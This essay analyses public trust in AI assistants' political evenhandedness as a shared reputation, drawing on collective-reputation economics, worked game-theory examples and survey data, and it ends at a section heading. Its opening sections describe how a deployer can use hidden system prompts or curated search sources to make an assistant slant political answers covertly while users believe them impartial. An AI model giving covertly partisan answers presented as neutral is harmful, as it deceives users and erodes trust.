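# Public trust in the evenhandedness of AI assistants as a shared resource

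## What evenhandedness means for an AI assistant, and the argument in outline

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are conversational products that answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about politics as well as about recipes and homework. Many of these people may expect a fairer answer than a politician, a pundit or a newspaper would give, and they may expect it of AI assistants in general rather than of one brand. If so, the companies behind these products share a reputation. Each company benefits from it, a partisan group can benefit too by building an assistant, and a scandal at one company may hurt the others. Whether this is true is largely an empirical question, but it also depends on what a fair answer to a political question would be and on who shapes each product's answers.

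Suppose two products send users' questions to the same model. One is a general assistant whose maker advertises it as neutral. The other is an app for voters that a campaign group has set up, under its own name and logo, to favour its party. Someone asks each of them, "Do you believe in affirmative action?" The first says it has no opinion and offers to lay out the main views. The second says no, because the policy fights discrimination by discriminating. The user has no way of telling that the two are related, and may well conclude that one AI was noncommittal and that another had weighed the matter and decided against the policy.

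The products are invented, but the replies come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, which treats both as correct. The noncommittal reply is the default. The hostile reply is correct when the developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action would, and in that setting OpenAI marks the neutral reply as a violation. OpenAI concedes in a note that the user may not know the default has been changed, and adds that some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies. The example concerns a single policy, but an instruction to favour a party would work the same way.

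### How one model gives two political answers

The general-purpose language model that both products use is a base model, and the company that trains it is the developer. A company, party or person who builds a product on a base model is a deployer, and each such product, with its own instructions, sources and name, is a deployment. (OpenAI calls its deployers "developers", which invites confusion.)

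A deployer's simplest tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users usually do not see. A language model produces its reply from all the text it receives, so the campaign group's app gives it a different input from the neutral assistant's even when the user types the same six words. The model itself has not changed, and if the group deleted its instruction, the next answer would revert to the default.

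Users are unlikely to notice. OpenAI generally lets a model tell people which model family it belongs to, but wants it to keep the text of its instructions private. The company also tells the model not to follow instructions without saying so where that would mislead the user, unless the instructions are explicitly marked confidential. In one of its examples, a deployer wants a bot called Fred to deflect if anyone asks whether it runs on GPT-4.

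The choice of sources can do the same job with no political instruction at all. Many assistants search the web before they answer and write from what they find. If a deployer restricts the search to a dozen friendly outlets, the model may summarise them faithfully and still give a tilted answer, complete with citations. Real products of this kind exist: according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Truth Social's chatbot relies on the answer engine Perplexity and seems to have significantly adjusted only the sources it cites. (Some deployers go further and retrain the model, which does change it.)

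So evenhandedness is a property of a deployment, and a good record for the base model does not guarantee it. OpenAI is fairly open about this. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) excludes web search from the tests because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that commitment does not cover other deployers of the same models.

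### A definition, and four things it is not

An assistant is evenhanded if it applies the same standards to competing political sides, whichever side is asking or being asked about. These standards include how much evidence it requires before asserting something, how charitably it states a case, how willing it is to help, and how hard it looks for faults. Slant, the opposite, is a systematic tilt of its answers toward one side.

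To test whether an assistant treats users alike, one can ask the same question as different users and check that the answers stay about the same. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this property "uniform neutrality" and writes it as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), where M is the system, x is the question, and K and L are two sets of metadata, such as what the system has stored about two different people. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a practical test by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). In that audit, 160 American ChatGPT users put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated the slant of every answer. The wording of the replies may vary a little. OpenAI allows a model to mirror the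 user's tone, as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay the same.

Evenhandedness toward the people being asked about does not require identical answers. If a court has convicted one party's treasurer of fraud and the other party's treasurer has a clean record, an evenhanded assistant gives different answers about the two. But it must treat each as it would have treated the other had the facts been reversed. A single answer can't show whether it does. Telling slant from chance takes many answers to matched questions.

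Evenhandedness is different from accuracy. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that there are many ways to deceive people with true statements, such as omitting the key fact, picking unrepresentative examples, or questioning the credibility of only some sources. An app that answered every question about one party with its real scandals, and every question about the other with its real achievements, would pass any fact-check but would not be evenhanded. Conversely, an assistant that described both parties' tax plans equally inaccurately would be evenhanded but useless.

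Refusing to answer is less safe than it looks. OpenAI treats refusing to discuss a divisive topic as an agenda in itself, since silence implicitly endorses the status quo. Fisher and colleagues also observe that a system refusing only one side's questions is biased overall, however neutral each refusal looks. Polite evasion is harder to classify. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the company's own automated grader with OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies as evenhanded although one of them, helpful and neutral in manner, had not engaged with the request. That pair fails the definition above because only one side got help.

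An assistant can hold every side to the same standards of evidence and still reach different verdicts about them, so evenhandedness does not require splitting every difference. Andrew Hall recalls in *AI's Political Architecture* that in February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done society more harm, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. An assistant that always lands in the middle has dropped its standards, and it rewards whichever side takes the more extreme position.

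Finally, an evenhanded assistant cannot be free of values and does not need to be. Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality rests on commitments such as tolerance and civility, that the political centre is also a position, and that inaction favours the stronger side. They conclude that complete neutrality is impossible and settle for approximations, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality comes in degrees. Their objections are strong against an assistant that claims to have no standpoint, but weaker against a demand for equal standards. Somebody still has to choose those standards, though, and the choice will suit some people better than others.

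Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, would rather let the public judge. On a controversial question, he wants the answer with "maximum equal approval". He would survey people on both sides, ask whether each answer fairly includes their view among others, and choose the answer with the highest approval rate that both sides share. Suppose one draft wins over 70% of one side and 40% of the other, a second wins 50% of each, and a third 20% of each. Stray would pick the second. This rule is attractive because anyone can measure approval, but it takes each side's willingness to approve as given. If one side's supporters approve only of answers that treat a false claim as an open question, an assistant has to move its answer toward their view to keep approval equal. Stray replies that where people value accuracy, the most approved answer will tend to be a rigorous one, but that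 condition will not hold in some disputes.

### Three questions to try it on

Suppose one party's leaders insist that violent crime rose last year, but every reliable count shows that it fell. An evenhanded assistant says that it fell. It can explain how officials and researchers compile the figures and what the doubters object to, and it would answer the same way if the other party had made the claim. How much it says about the doubters' case may reasonably depend on the user. Stray thinks an assistant should give a flat-earther the best arguments for a flat earth, in the hope that the arguments for a round one prove more convincing, but should not give the flat-earth arguments to everyone else. This is compatible with equal standards as long as the assistant reaches the same conclusion for every user. Deciding which facts are settled is, in Hall's words, "enormously difficult", and an assistant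 could be slanted by declaring questions settled more readily when the evidence is against one side than when it is against the other.

Whether abortion should be legal is a different kind of question. Parts of it are factual, such as the medical risks of the procedure, and an assistant should treat those as it would the crime figures. The rest depends on what people owe to a fetus and to a pregnant woman, and the two sides disagree about the standards for judging that. An assistant that gave a verdict would have to take its premises from one side. To be evenhanded, it should put each side's case in terms that side's supporters would accept, without giving a verdict. OpenAI asks for roughly this on euthanasia, but wants its models to state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. That seems right, but it shows a limit of the definition. Treating the sides equally requires first deciding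 which views count as sides, and political parties once disagreed about slavery.

Suppose a user asks for a speech in favour of one party's tax plan. An evenhanded assistant can write this one-sided speech if it would write an equally good one for the opposing plan. OpenAI's guidance is to comply with such requests; in its example about a three-storey limit on city buildings, the faulty reply declines and argues back. The key difference is that this user asked for advocacy and knows what it is, while the voter with the campaign group's app may receive identical text believing it is an impartial answer.

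### Reputation, desert and the five premises

That voter's belief is a matter of reputation, meaning what people believe about a source, which can differ from what the source deserves. People may believe a slanted assistant is fair, or doubt a fair one because of a false accusation. Survey methods like Stray's fall somewhere between reputation and actual fairness, since they measure how fair an answer seems to partisans.

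People may trust a particular assistant, such as Claude, because it has served them well, or they may trust whatever "the AI" says, with only a vague idea of which company made it. The second kind of trust attaches to a group whose members people do not tell apart. Economists use the term "collective reputation" for such cases. The campaign group's app has no record of its own, so it relies on this second kind of trust. The argument that this trust is a shared resource, open to misuse, needs five premises.

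1. *Many people credit AI assistants with evenhandedness.* They need not think assistants perfect, only fairer than politicians, pundits and the press. Surveys would refute this if people rated assistants no higher than newspapers, or if they trusted them with spreadsheets and had formed no view about politics. It would also fail if nearly all the credit came from one party's supporters, since any friendly newspaper enjoys as much.

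2. *That credit makes assistants more useful and more persuasive.* Two people in a quarrel can use a source as referee only if both think it fair, and anyone who suspects a tilt has to check or discount every answer. The same confidence may lower a reader's guard. To test the persuasive part, experimenters can show people identical text under different labels. If it changes as many minds under a party's name as under a neutral assistant's, the arguments are doing the work and the reputation adds nothing.

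3. *People extend the credit, in part, to assistants as a kind.* Complete sharing is more than the argument requires, but some sharing is essential. If people who learn that one assistant is slanted think no worse of the others, each company simply looks after its own name. They might even think better of the others by contrast, in which case misuse would be a gift to honest competitors.

4. *Partisan actors can draw on the credit without earning it.* This is false if users quickly recognise a partisan deployment and discount what it tells them, or if developers reliably keep such deployments off their models. An openly partisan assistant is a doubtful case. Its users may have wanted a partisan product and taken it as one, and then it borrows little from anybody.

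5. *Such use can deplete the credit for everyone, while the partisan actor bears only part of the cost.* If exposure would do 100 units of damage to assistants as a whole and 5 of them would fall on the culprit, then any misuse worth more than 5 to the culprit looks worthwhile. A campaign that closes its app after election day may bear almost nothing. Two findings would tell against this premise: that trust in assistants barely moves after a scandal, or that the punishment lands on the guilty product alone. Timing matters too, because a covert partisan assistant persuades best while nobody knows what it is, and harms the others only once people find out or a rival makes the accusation.

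All five premises could be true even if assistants do not deserve the public's trust. Depleting that trust would then correct a mistaken belief, which a campaign to protect the trust would prolong. The case for protection therefore also depends on assistants actually being reasonably evenhanded, and surveys of what people believe about them cannot show that they are.

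## How a reputation can be a shared resource

Public trust in AI assistants in general would belong to no company, and anyone who built an assistant could use it. Economists have long studied shared resources like this, mostly fisheries, pastures and groundwater. Some have applied the same ideas to reputations, usually those of apple growers and winemakers. Much of this work predicts that members of a group will damage a reputation they share, but some of it predicts the opposite. Which prediction fits AI assistants depends on who makes them and on what users can find out.

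### Two tests for sorting goods

Economists classify goods by whether people can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Bread is a private good because a baker can refuse to hand over a loaf, and a loaf that one person eats is gone. National defence is a public good because no resident can be shut out of it, and protecting one resident doesn't reduce the protection of others. A half-empty cinema is a toll good because it can turn people away, although one more viewer takes nothing from the others. An ocean fishery is a common-pool resource because it is hard to close off, yet every fish that one boat lands is a fish the other boats can't catch. Common-pool resources tend to be overused. In a fishery, this happens because each boat keeps its whole catch while all the boats share the depletion.

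It is also hard to stop others from using the reputation of AI assistants. Champagne houses can sue an outside producer who prints "Champagne" on a bottle, but nobody owns the term "AI assistant", so a campaign group can use it on its website without permission. If one developer refuses to serve the group, the group can go to another or run a model that is free to download.

The other test, whether one person's use leaves less for others, gives a mixed result. When an assistant gives a fair answer to someone who expected one, the next person can trust assistants as much as before, and perhaps more if the first person checked the answer. But if a campaign group passes off slanted answers as impartial and its users find out, they may trust the next assistant less. So the reputation is a public good as long as people use it honestly, and it becomes a common-pool resource when somebody uses it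 to deceive. It is more like a lake than a fishery, because people can swim in a lake without using up the water, but a factory can pollute it by piping in waste.

The label "common-pool resource" therefore fits misuse but is otherwise misleading. Governments set fishing quotas because even honest fishermen can deplete a stock, but fair answers don't deplete trust, so limiting them would not protect it. Catching a fish also reduces the stock immediately, whereas covert slant hurts other assistants only once it is exposed. Trust also needs upkeep, a problem that fisheries mostly lack. If one company spends heavily on testing its assistant for slant, its rivals benefit from some of the resulting trust without paying for it. This free riding can leave the shared reputation weaker than it could be, even if nobody cheats.

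Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, distinguish use from misuse in a similar way. A firm "extracts" from a shared reputation when it sells poor goods at the high price buyers will pay because of past quality, and builds on the reputation when its goods are better than buyers expect. By that definition, an assistant that is exactly as fair as people expect does neither, and the more fairness people expect, the harder it is for an assistant to build on the shared reputation.

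### Why a bad name can outlast those who earned it

Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) presented the first formal economic model of a group reputation. It traces such reputations to a group's history rather than to a trait its members share. They arise when people can observe individual conduct only imperfectly. If every member's record were public, nobody would need to judge by the group. Members would have no reason to behave well, however, if their records were completely hidden. AI assistants fall between these two cases, as many people know a few stories about ChatGPT and nothing about an app that appeared last month.

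In the working paper behind the article, Tirole imagines clients who each hire a stranger and must decide how far to trust them. Some strangers never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when they benefit from it. The client may have heard about a stranger's past cheating, but often hasn't. Suppose, for illustration, that out of 100 strangers, 20 are honest, 10 are dishonest and 70 are opportunists, and that half of those who cheat have records that look clean. If the opportunists behave, 95 strangers have clean records, and 90 of them, or about 95%, will act honestly. Clients therefore trust a clean record, which gives opportunists a good reason to keep theirs clean. If the opportunists cheat, 60 strangers have clean records, and only the 20 honest ones, a third, will act honestly. Clients then ignore clean records, and opportunists gain nothing by keeping one.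 With suitable payoffs, either situation can sustain itself.

Tirole then adds a single period in which the temptation is so great that every opportunist cheats. The temptation then passes, but those who gave in have stained their records, so they have less to lose and carry on cheating. Newcomers have clean records, but clients can't tell them from undiscovered cheats and distrust them too. If that suspicion takes long enough to fade, newcomers do better by cheating from the start, and the next cohort faces the same suspicion. A crackdown that lasts a single period fails for the same reason, although Tirole presents this as an example, not a general result.

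*The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) extends the model to conditions that vary by chance. A group with a strong reputation can keep it when conditions worsen, while a group with a poor one may not benefit when they improve. Some evidence for this comes from Italian wine. Castriota and Delmastro (2015) followed the reputations of wine denominations from 1978 to 2008 and found that bad collective behaviour in the past made a denomination more likely to keep a bad reputation.

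A company that launched a scrupulously fair assistant after a scandal might then get little credit for it, and have little reason to keep up the effort. But AI companies should expect a less bleak outcome than the one in Tirole's model. In his model, every opportunist becomes corrupt on the same bad day, which is a far bigger event than the exposure of one campaign's app. Suspicion also lasts only because the tainted members are slow to leave, whereas companies replace their AI models every few months. Newcomers wouldn't have to wait long to be trusted if people blamed a scandal on a particular model, though replacing it would help much less if they blamed "AI".

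### Group size and the incentive to keep quality up

Tirole's groups have no particular size. Winfree and McCluskey ask what happens as a group grows. They assume a fixed number of identical firms, N, that sell under one name. Buyers can't trace a product to the firm that made it, and they learn about average quality only after a delay. The shared reputation R then changes over time according to

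dR/dt = s(q̄ − R)

where q̄ is the current average quality of all N firms and s is the speed at which buyers learn. When quality is above the reputation, the reputation rises toward it, and when quality is below, the reputation falls.

If ten firms have a quality of 80 out of 100 and a shared reputation of 80, and one cuts its quality to 30, the average quality drops to 75. If s is 0.5 a year, the reputation falls at first by 2.5 points a year and eventually settles at 75. Meanwhile, the firm that cut its quality sells goods of quality 30 at a price buyers would pay for quality near 80. With only two firms, the same cut would lower the average to 55, and the reputation would fall five times as fast.

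Winfree and McCluskey use this to work out how much quality each firm will choose. A firm keeps improving its product only as long as this raises the price by at least (1 + rN/s) times the cost of the improvement, where r is the firm's discount rate for future profits. With r at 5% a year and s at 0.5, that multiple is 1.1 for a firm on its own, 2 in a group of ten and 11 in a group of a hundred. It rises with the size of the group because each firm pays the whole cost of its improvement, which raises the group's average quality by only one Nth as much.

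Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each firm expects the others to lower their quality as the shared reputation falls. That expectation gives each firm an extra reason to maintain the reputation. If the others kept their quality constant regardless of the reputation, the multiple would be N(1 + r/s), or 11 for ten firms and 110 for a hundred.

The speed of learning, s, matters as much as the number of firms. Someone who bites into a mealy apple knows it at once, but a person who reads a slanted answer may never find out, so s is probably very low for evenhandedness. Lowering s from 0.5 to 0.05 would raise the multiple for ten firms in the first formula from 2 to 11, as high as for a hundred apple growers.

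Winfree and McCluskey had Washington State apples in mind. Growers there share a sticker that certifies an apple's origin but not its taste, and the grading system rewards colour, shape and size. Buyers paid for the state's reputation, but an earlier study by Quagrainie, McCluskey and Loureiro found that this reputation, though still positive, was declining between 1996 and 1999. The industry persuaded the state legislature to ban most sales of the previous year's crop after 1 October. Evans Fruit, a packing house, sued to overturn the ban, and a county judge ruled in its favour in 2002. The story fits the model well, although Winfree and McCluskey don't test free riding against other explanations for the decline.

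### Ten deployers and one covert slant

Suppose ten deployers share a reputation, and one of them can gain 3 by secretly slanting its answers. The group will eventually lose 10 in trust, split equally among the ten. The deployer that slants its answers loses 1 and comes out 2 ahead, so it defects, which is the game theory term for breaking ranks. The other nine lose 9 between them. Each of them faces the same choice, and if all ten defect and the damage adds up, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending up 7 worse off than if nobody had defected. Even then, no single deployer would have done better by holding back.

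If a deployer gains 3 by defecting and the resulting loss of 10 is split equally among all deployers, whether it benefits depends on how many deployers there are. With two or three, its share of the loss is 5 or 3.33, which is more than it gains, so it has no incentive to defect. With four, its share falls to 2.5, and it comes out ahead by defecting.

Tracing works in a similar way. Suppose users have a chance t of learning which deployer was responsible, and that deployer then bears the whole loss. Its expected loss is 10t + 1(1 − t), or 1 + 9t, and slant no longer benefits the deployer once t is above two ninths, about 22%.

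Now suppose one of the ten firms is so large that it bears 7 of the 10 units of any loss, while the other nine split the remaining 3 equally. The large firm would lose a net 4 units by defecting, so it has no incentive to. Each small firm bears a third of a unit, so it has more incentive to defect than before.

| Situation | Loss the defector expects to bear | Net result for the defector | Does it defect? |
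|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal deployers, no tracing | 1 | +2 | Yes |
| Two equal deployers, no tracing | 5 | −2 | No |
| Ten equal deployers, 10% chance of tracing | 1.9 | +1.1 | Yes |
| Ten equal deployers, 50% chance of tracing | 5.5 | −2.5 | No |
| Dominant firm, bears 7 of 10 | 7 | −4 | No |
| Small deployer beside the dominant firm | 0.33 | +2.67 | Yes |

All of these figures assume that the slant is eventually discovered. If the chance of discovery is only 50%, every expected loss halves, and even one of two deployers would defect, since it would expect to gain 3 and lose 2.5. The dominant firm would still not defect. It would also have a reason to police the others, because stopping one small defector spares it a loss of 7 if discovery is certain, or an expected loss of 3.5 if the chance is 50%.

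### Managing a shared name

Management scholars call this problem the "reputation commons", a term that dates to 2002 work by King, Lenox and Barnett. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, review the research that followed. Outsiders judge a firm by its industry partly because firms in an industry resemble one another, and partly because outsiders lack the knowledge to tell them apart. A shocking event at one firm also strongly affects how people see the other firms. After an accident at one chemical company, for example, shareholders punished the whole industry.

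Yue and Ingram also note that the problem disappears if a firm can set itself apart. But this can be difficult. Nike, Gap and Starbucks suffered from campaigns against their industries even though they offered better working conditions than their peers. Activists sometimes prefer to target the more responsible firms because those are more likely to give in. A developer with an unusually good record on political fairness could attract extra scrutiny for the same reason.

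Firms that the public can't tell apart can try to protect their reputation together. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation channels for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. These communities tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that the users had helped to write, and monitors who answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. The users also had low-cost ways to settle disputes, and the state let them organise.

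*Organising collective reputation* (Megyesi and Mike, 2016) argues that a shared reputation has the structure of a common-pool resource, so Ostrom's conditions should help to preserve it. The paper examined two groups of Hungarian winemakers who had set up quality checks to protect their joint name, and concluded that the conditions applied. Two groups are a small sample, and winemakers in one district have advantages that AI companies lack. Gal and Jambor (2020), who also studied Hungarian wine, found that a group must be homogeneous to agree on higher standards. *Communities after markets*, which traces two Hungarian winemaking communities from 1990 to 2014, argues that producers are more likely to organise once private firms and their markets are in place. The market for AI assistants is young, and its members have little in common. They include a company worth a trillion dollars, a school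 that offers a homework helper, and a party's campaign office.

New York's commercial banks once shared a reputation, because depositors who doubted one bank during a panic soon doubted the others. The banks therefore used their clearing house, the association through which they settled payments, to enforce prudence. Yue and Ingram attribute the clearing house's success partly to its power to inspect, punish and expel members, and partly to a close-knit community in which misconduct was easy to spot. By contrast, King and Lenox found that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which followed the Bhopal disaster, failed to reduce its members' pollution.

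AI assistants currently do badly on most of Ostrom's conditions. Anyone can join the group that shares the reputation, and outsiders can't easily monitor a deployment whose system prompt they can't read. A developer can cut off a customer, but only from its own models.

### When a shared name improves behaviour

Several economists have found that sharing a name can make firms try harder. *The Economics of Collective Brands* (Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2011) presents a model in which a small producer sells too little for buyers to learn much about it, so its good work goes unnoticed and it has little reason to do any. If it joins others under one label, buyers can learn about quality from many more products. When the group can monitor its members and expel those who neglect quality, a larger group gives each member a stronger incentive to do good work. When it can't, sharing a label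 strengthens that incentive only if the group stays fairly small and effort makes a large difference to quality.

Fishman and colleagues cite two findings that fit the idea of reputation as a shared resource. In a study of Italian wine, Castriota and Delmastro found that a label's reputation rose with the number of bottles sold and fell with the number of producers. In a laboratory experiment by Huck and Lünser, more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when they knew only the record of the seller they were dealing with. But average quality declined as the number of sellers grew.

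*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) is mainly about complacency. A firm with an excellent reputation gains little from one more good result, so it has less reason to keep working hard. In the paper's main model, two firms, each either competent or not, sell under separate names or a shared one. If half of all firms are competent and only a competent firm can make a good watch, one good watch proves that a firm selling under its own name is competent, and nothing can improve its reputation further. Under a shared name, the same watch raises a buyer's confidence in each firm's competence only to 75%, because the other firm may have made it, so both firms can still improve their reputations. But a shared name also tempts each firm to rely on the other's future efforts, so it gives a stronger incentive than separate names mainly to impatient firms, which care most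 about the near future.

The watch is a poor model for evenhandedness, because a slanted assistant still gives many fair answers, so one clear case of covert slant is much stronger evidence than one fair answer. Neeman and colleagues call this situation "quality control", and in it their result reverses. If buyers start out very confident in the firms, separate names give the stronger incentive. A shared name does better when buyers start out very doubtful and the firms are fairly impatient, because a firm on its own might give up after one failure, whereas a shared reputation is easier to repair. So if most people do think assistants are fair, this model supports making them easy to tell apart. A shared name would help more after trust had collapsed.

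### A few large developers and many small deployers

The models above mostly treat the members of a group as equals. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2023) is closer to the AI market because it models a "global" player and many "local" ones that jointly determine quality, like a franchise chain and its branches. Pooling what customers learn at every branch reveals more about the chain, which strengthens the chain's incentive to maintain quality, but it also lets each branch free-ride on the others. If the developer is the chain and its deployers are the branches, every deployment is another test of the developer's base model.

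AI developers meet several of the favourable conditions. There are few developers, people know their names, and the largest would bear a big share of any general loss of trust. But the discipline that Nocke and Strausz describe works only if customers know which chain a branch belongs to, and users of an AI app may not know whose model it runs on. OpenAI's rules, for instance, let a deployer withhold the model's name from users. Someone who catches such an app slanting its answers can't hold the right developer responsible and may think less of AI in general instead.

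Small deployers fit the more pessimistic models because they are numerous and each bears a tiny share of the damage. Washington's apple growers cut quality to save money and would have been happy to sell good apples at the same cost. But a small deployer running a covertly partisan assistant wants the slant itself, so making fair answers cheaper would not remove the temptation.

Partisan slant is also hard to capture with a single reputation. Everyone dislikes a mealy apple, but supporters of the favoured party may like a slanted assistant and think better of AI because of it, while their opponents think worse of AI. The equation for R would then need a separate version for each side, and an average of the two could stay level while trust in assistants as neutral referees collapsed.

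A dominant developer could do much of the policing itself, since it has the most to lose. Several developers of similar size would find it harder. Suppose there are four, a partisan deployer would pay one of them 0.5 in fees, and the eventual scandal would cost each of them 2.5. If one developer could prevent the scandal by refusing the deployer, it should refuse. But if the deployer can take the same instructions to a competitor, the developer that refuses loses the 0.5 fee and still loses 2.5 from the scandal.

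## What surveys say about trust in AI assistants' neutrality

A poll about "trust in AI" may measure any of several attitudes. The same person can fear what AI will do to jobs, dislike the company behind ChatGPT, trust ChatGPT's summary of a tax bill, and still suspect it of leaning left. Premise 1, that many people consider AI assistants evenhanded, concerns only the last of these attitudes, and pollsters rarely ask about it. They more often ask about AI's effect on society, the companies that make it, or the reliability of assistants, which they usually call "chatbots".

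### Four attitudes under one word

People's opinions about AI's effect on society don't reliably indicate what they think of its answers. For *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. Yet about half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, although younger people use chatbots more.

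In the same survey, about six in ten respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. This doesn't measure trust in assistants' neutrality either, because respondents may have been thinking of privacy, layoffs or the speed of development.

Asking people whether they trust chatbots' answers comes closer to measuring trust in their neutrality. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*, analysed a survey of 2,954 Americans that Washington University's Weidenbaum Center ran in October 2025. Asked how much of the time they trust political information from chatbots, only 12% said "most of the time" or "just about always", and more than half said "almost never". But the "almost never" group could include people who think chatbots are impartial and distrust them only because they expect invented facts.

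### Polls that do ask about fairness

*AI & Politics ‘24* (Rainie and Husser, 2024), an Elon University poll of 1,020 American adults in April 2024, asked the most direct question about neutrality. Respondents were asked whether AI systems' answers about politics and public policy were "mostly fair to" or "mostly biased against" the views and experiences of various groups. For Republicans, 12% said the answers were mostly fair to them, 23% said mostly biased against them, and 63% were not sure. For Democrats, the figures were 17%, 18% and 64%. Most respondents were unsure about either party, so AI systems had little public reputation for fairness or bias that spring. People who had used a chatbot were more likely to have an opinion, and more likely to say the answers were fair to every group.

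That poll is now more than two years old, and chatbot use has grown a great deal since, but a newer study suggests that opinions are still not firmly held. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an online experiment with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. After a short conversation with ChatGPT about economic policy, participants placed it on a five-point scale from "a strong left-wing bias" to "a strong right-wing bias", with "relatively neutral" in the middle. Most of the control group, who had read nothing about bias beforehand, had no strong opinion. Participants who had first read a paragraph warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party were more likely to see a bias against their own side, whichever side that was.

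Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* reports that, in a survey of 1,000 adults in June 2025, 35% called generative AI a "neutral" tool, 39% said it was not, and 26% were unsure. Because of how the options were worded, these answers don't show whether people expect AI to handle a question about abortion evenhandedly. The "yes" option added that "it all depends on how it is used", and the "no" option said that AI comes with a set of assumptions however people use it. Someone who thinks a campaign group could easily turn ChatGPT into a propagandist should therefore answer yes, while someone who thinks it treats both parties fairly but has a Western or commercial outlook should answer no.

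The best recent measure comes from the Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026). The project, a collaboration of news and research organisations, surveyed 1,092 adults and 1,009 teenagers across the United States in February 2026. Respondents had to name the one source that does best at various things, one of which was to "treat all sides fairly". Only 11% chose AI chatbots for this, while 25% chose independent creators (including influencers), 28% chose national news and 30% chose local news.

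Because people could choose only one source, this question understates how many consider chatbots fair. A respondent who thought chatbots very fair but the local paper slightly fairer would be counted only as choosing the paper. Two thirds of respondents also said they never get news from chatbots, so many had little experience on which to judge them. But even if everyone who chose chatbots belonged to the remaining third, only about one in three of those users would have called them the fairest source.

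### Chatbots beside the press and the politicians

Premise 1 compares assistants with politicians, pundits and the press. Most of the available comparisons measure trust or accuracy rather than fairness, but the general public rates chatbots lower in all of them. The broadest comparison, an international one, is in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report. In it, 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, while 37% trusted most news most of the time.

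For Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), the pollster Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters in May 2026 which they found more accurate about political candidates, answers from AI tools or information from the candidates themselves. Thirty-six percent chose the candidates, 14% chose AI tools, 14% rated the two equally accurate, and 36% thought neither was accurate.

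| Survey | What respondents judged | AI chatbots | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, October 2025, US | Trust its political information at least most of the time | 12% | Traditional media 37%, social media 20% |
| Reuters Institute, 2026, international | Trust its news | 20% | News in general 37% |
| Media Insight Project, February 2026, US | Best at treating all sides fairly | 11% | Local news 30%, national news 28%, independent creators 25% |
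| Caucus AI, May 2026, US | More accurate about candidates | 14% | The candidates themselves 36% |

The result for candidates is weaker evidence than it seems. A candidate's website is the natural place to learn what the candidate promises, even for a voter who expects it to be thoroughly one-sided. A question about which source is fairer to the candidate's opponent might have produced the opposite result. The comparison with the press is stronger evidence because the Media Insight Project asked explicitly about fairness.

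People are even more wary of using an assistant to decide how to vote. In Verasight's March 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, *Views on AI in elections*, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to support. Some of them may think they should make that decision themselves, however fair the chatbot is.

### Why users trust chatbots more than non-users do

Trust in news from chatbots is much higher among people who use them for news. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of these users trust it, compared with 17% of other people. The 44% isn't directly comparable to the 37% of all people who trust most news, because people who get news from chatbots are unusually keen on news and may also trust newspapers more than the average person does. Finding out whether they trust chatbots more than the press would require measuring the same users' trust in both.

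The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust chatbot news, compared with about 17% of non-users. This gap could arise even if using chatbots had no effect on trust, because people who already trust chatbot news may be more likely to use it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people trust chatbot news from the start, and 44 of them decide to use it, along with 56 of the 800 who don't trust it. If nobody changes their mind, 44% of the 100 users trust chatbot news, as do 156 of the 900 non-users, or about 17%.

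Much of the gap probably does arise this way. The Reuters Institute points out that people choose to get news from a chatbot but come across it on social media while doing something else, so trust matters more to whether they use a chatbot at all. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users why they stayed away, majorities gave concern about accuracy as a reason, though lack of interest was the most common major reason and people also worried about privacy. A third factor, such as age or enthusiasm for new technology, could also raise both trust and use.

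Using chatbots may even lower trust in them. The Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in August 2025, about half of the people who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. A third found it difficult to tell what was true. Adults under 30 were more likely to report inaccurate news than those over 65 (59% to 36%). To find out how use affects trust, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they started using chatbots, or randomly give some people access.

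In the example of 1,000 people, 156 of the 200 who trust chatbot news don't use it. If the real proportions are similar, most people who trust chatbot news did not come to trust it by reading it. Some may have found chatbots reliable for recipes or spreadsheets, and others may be going by what they have heard. Either way, a new and unknown assistant could benefit from this trust, since it doesn't depend on any particular product's record with the news.

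### What habitual users have in mind
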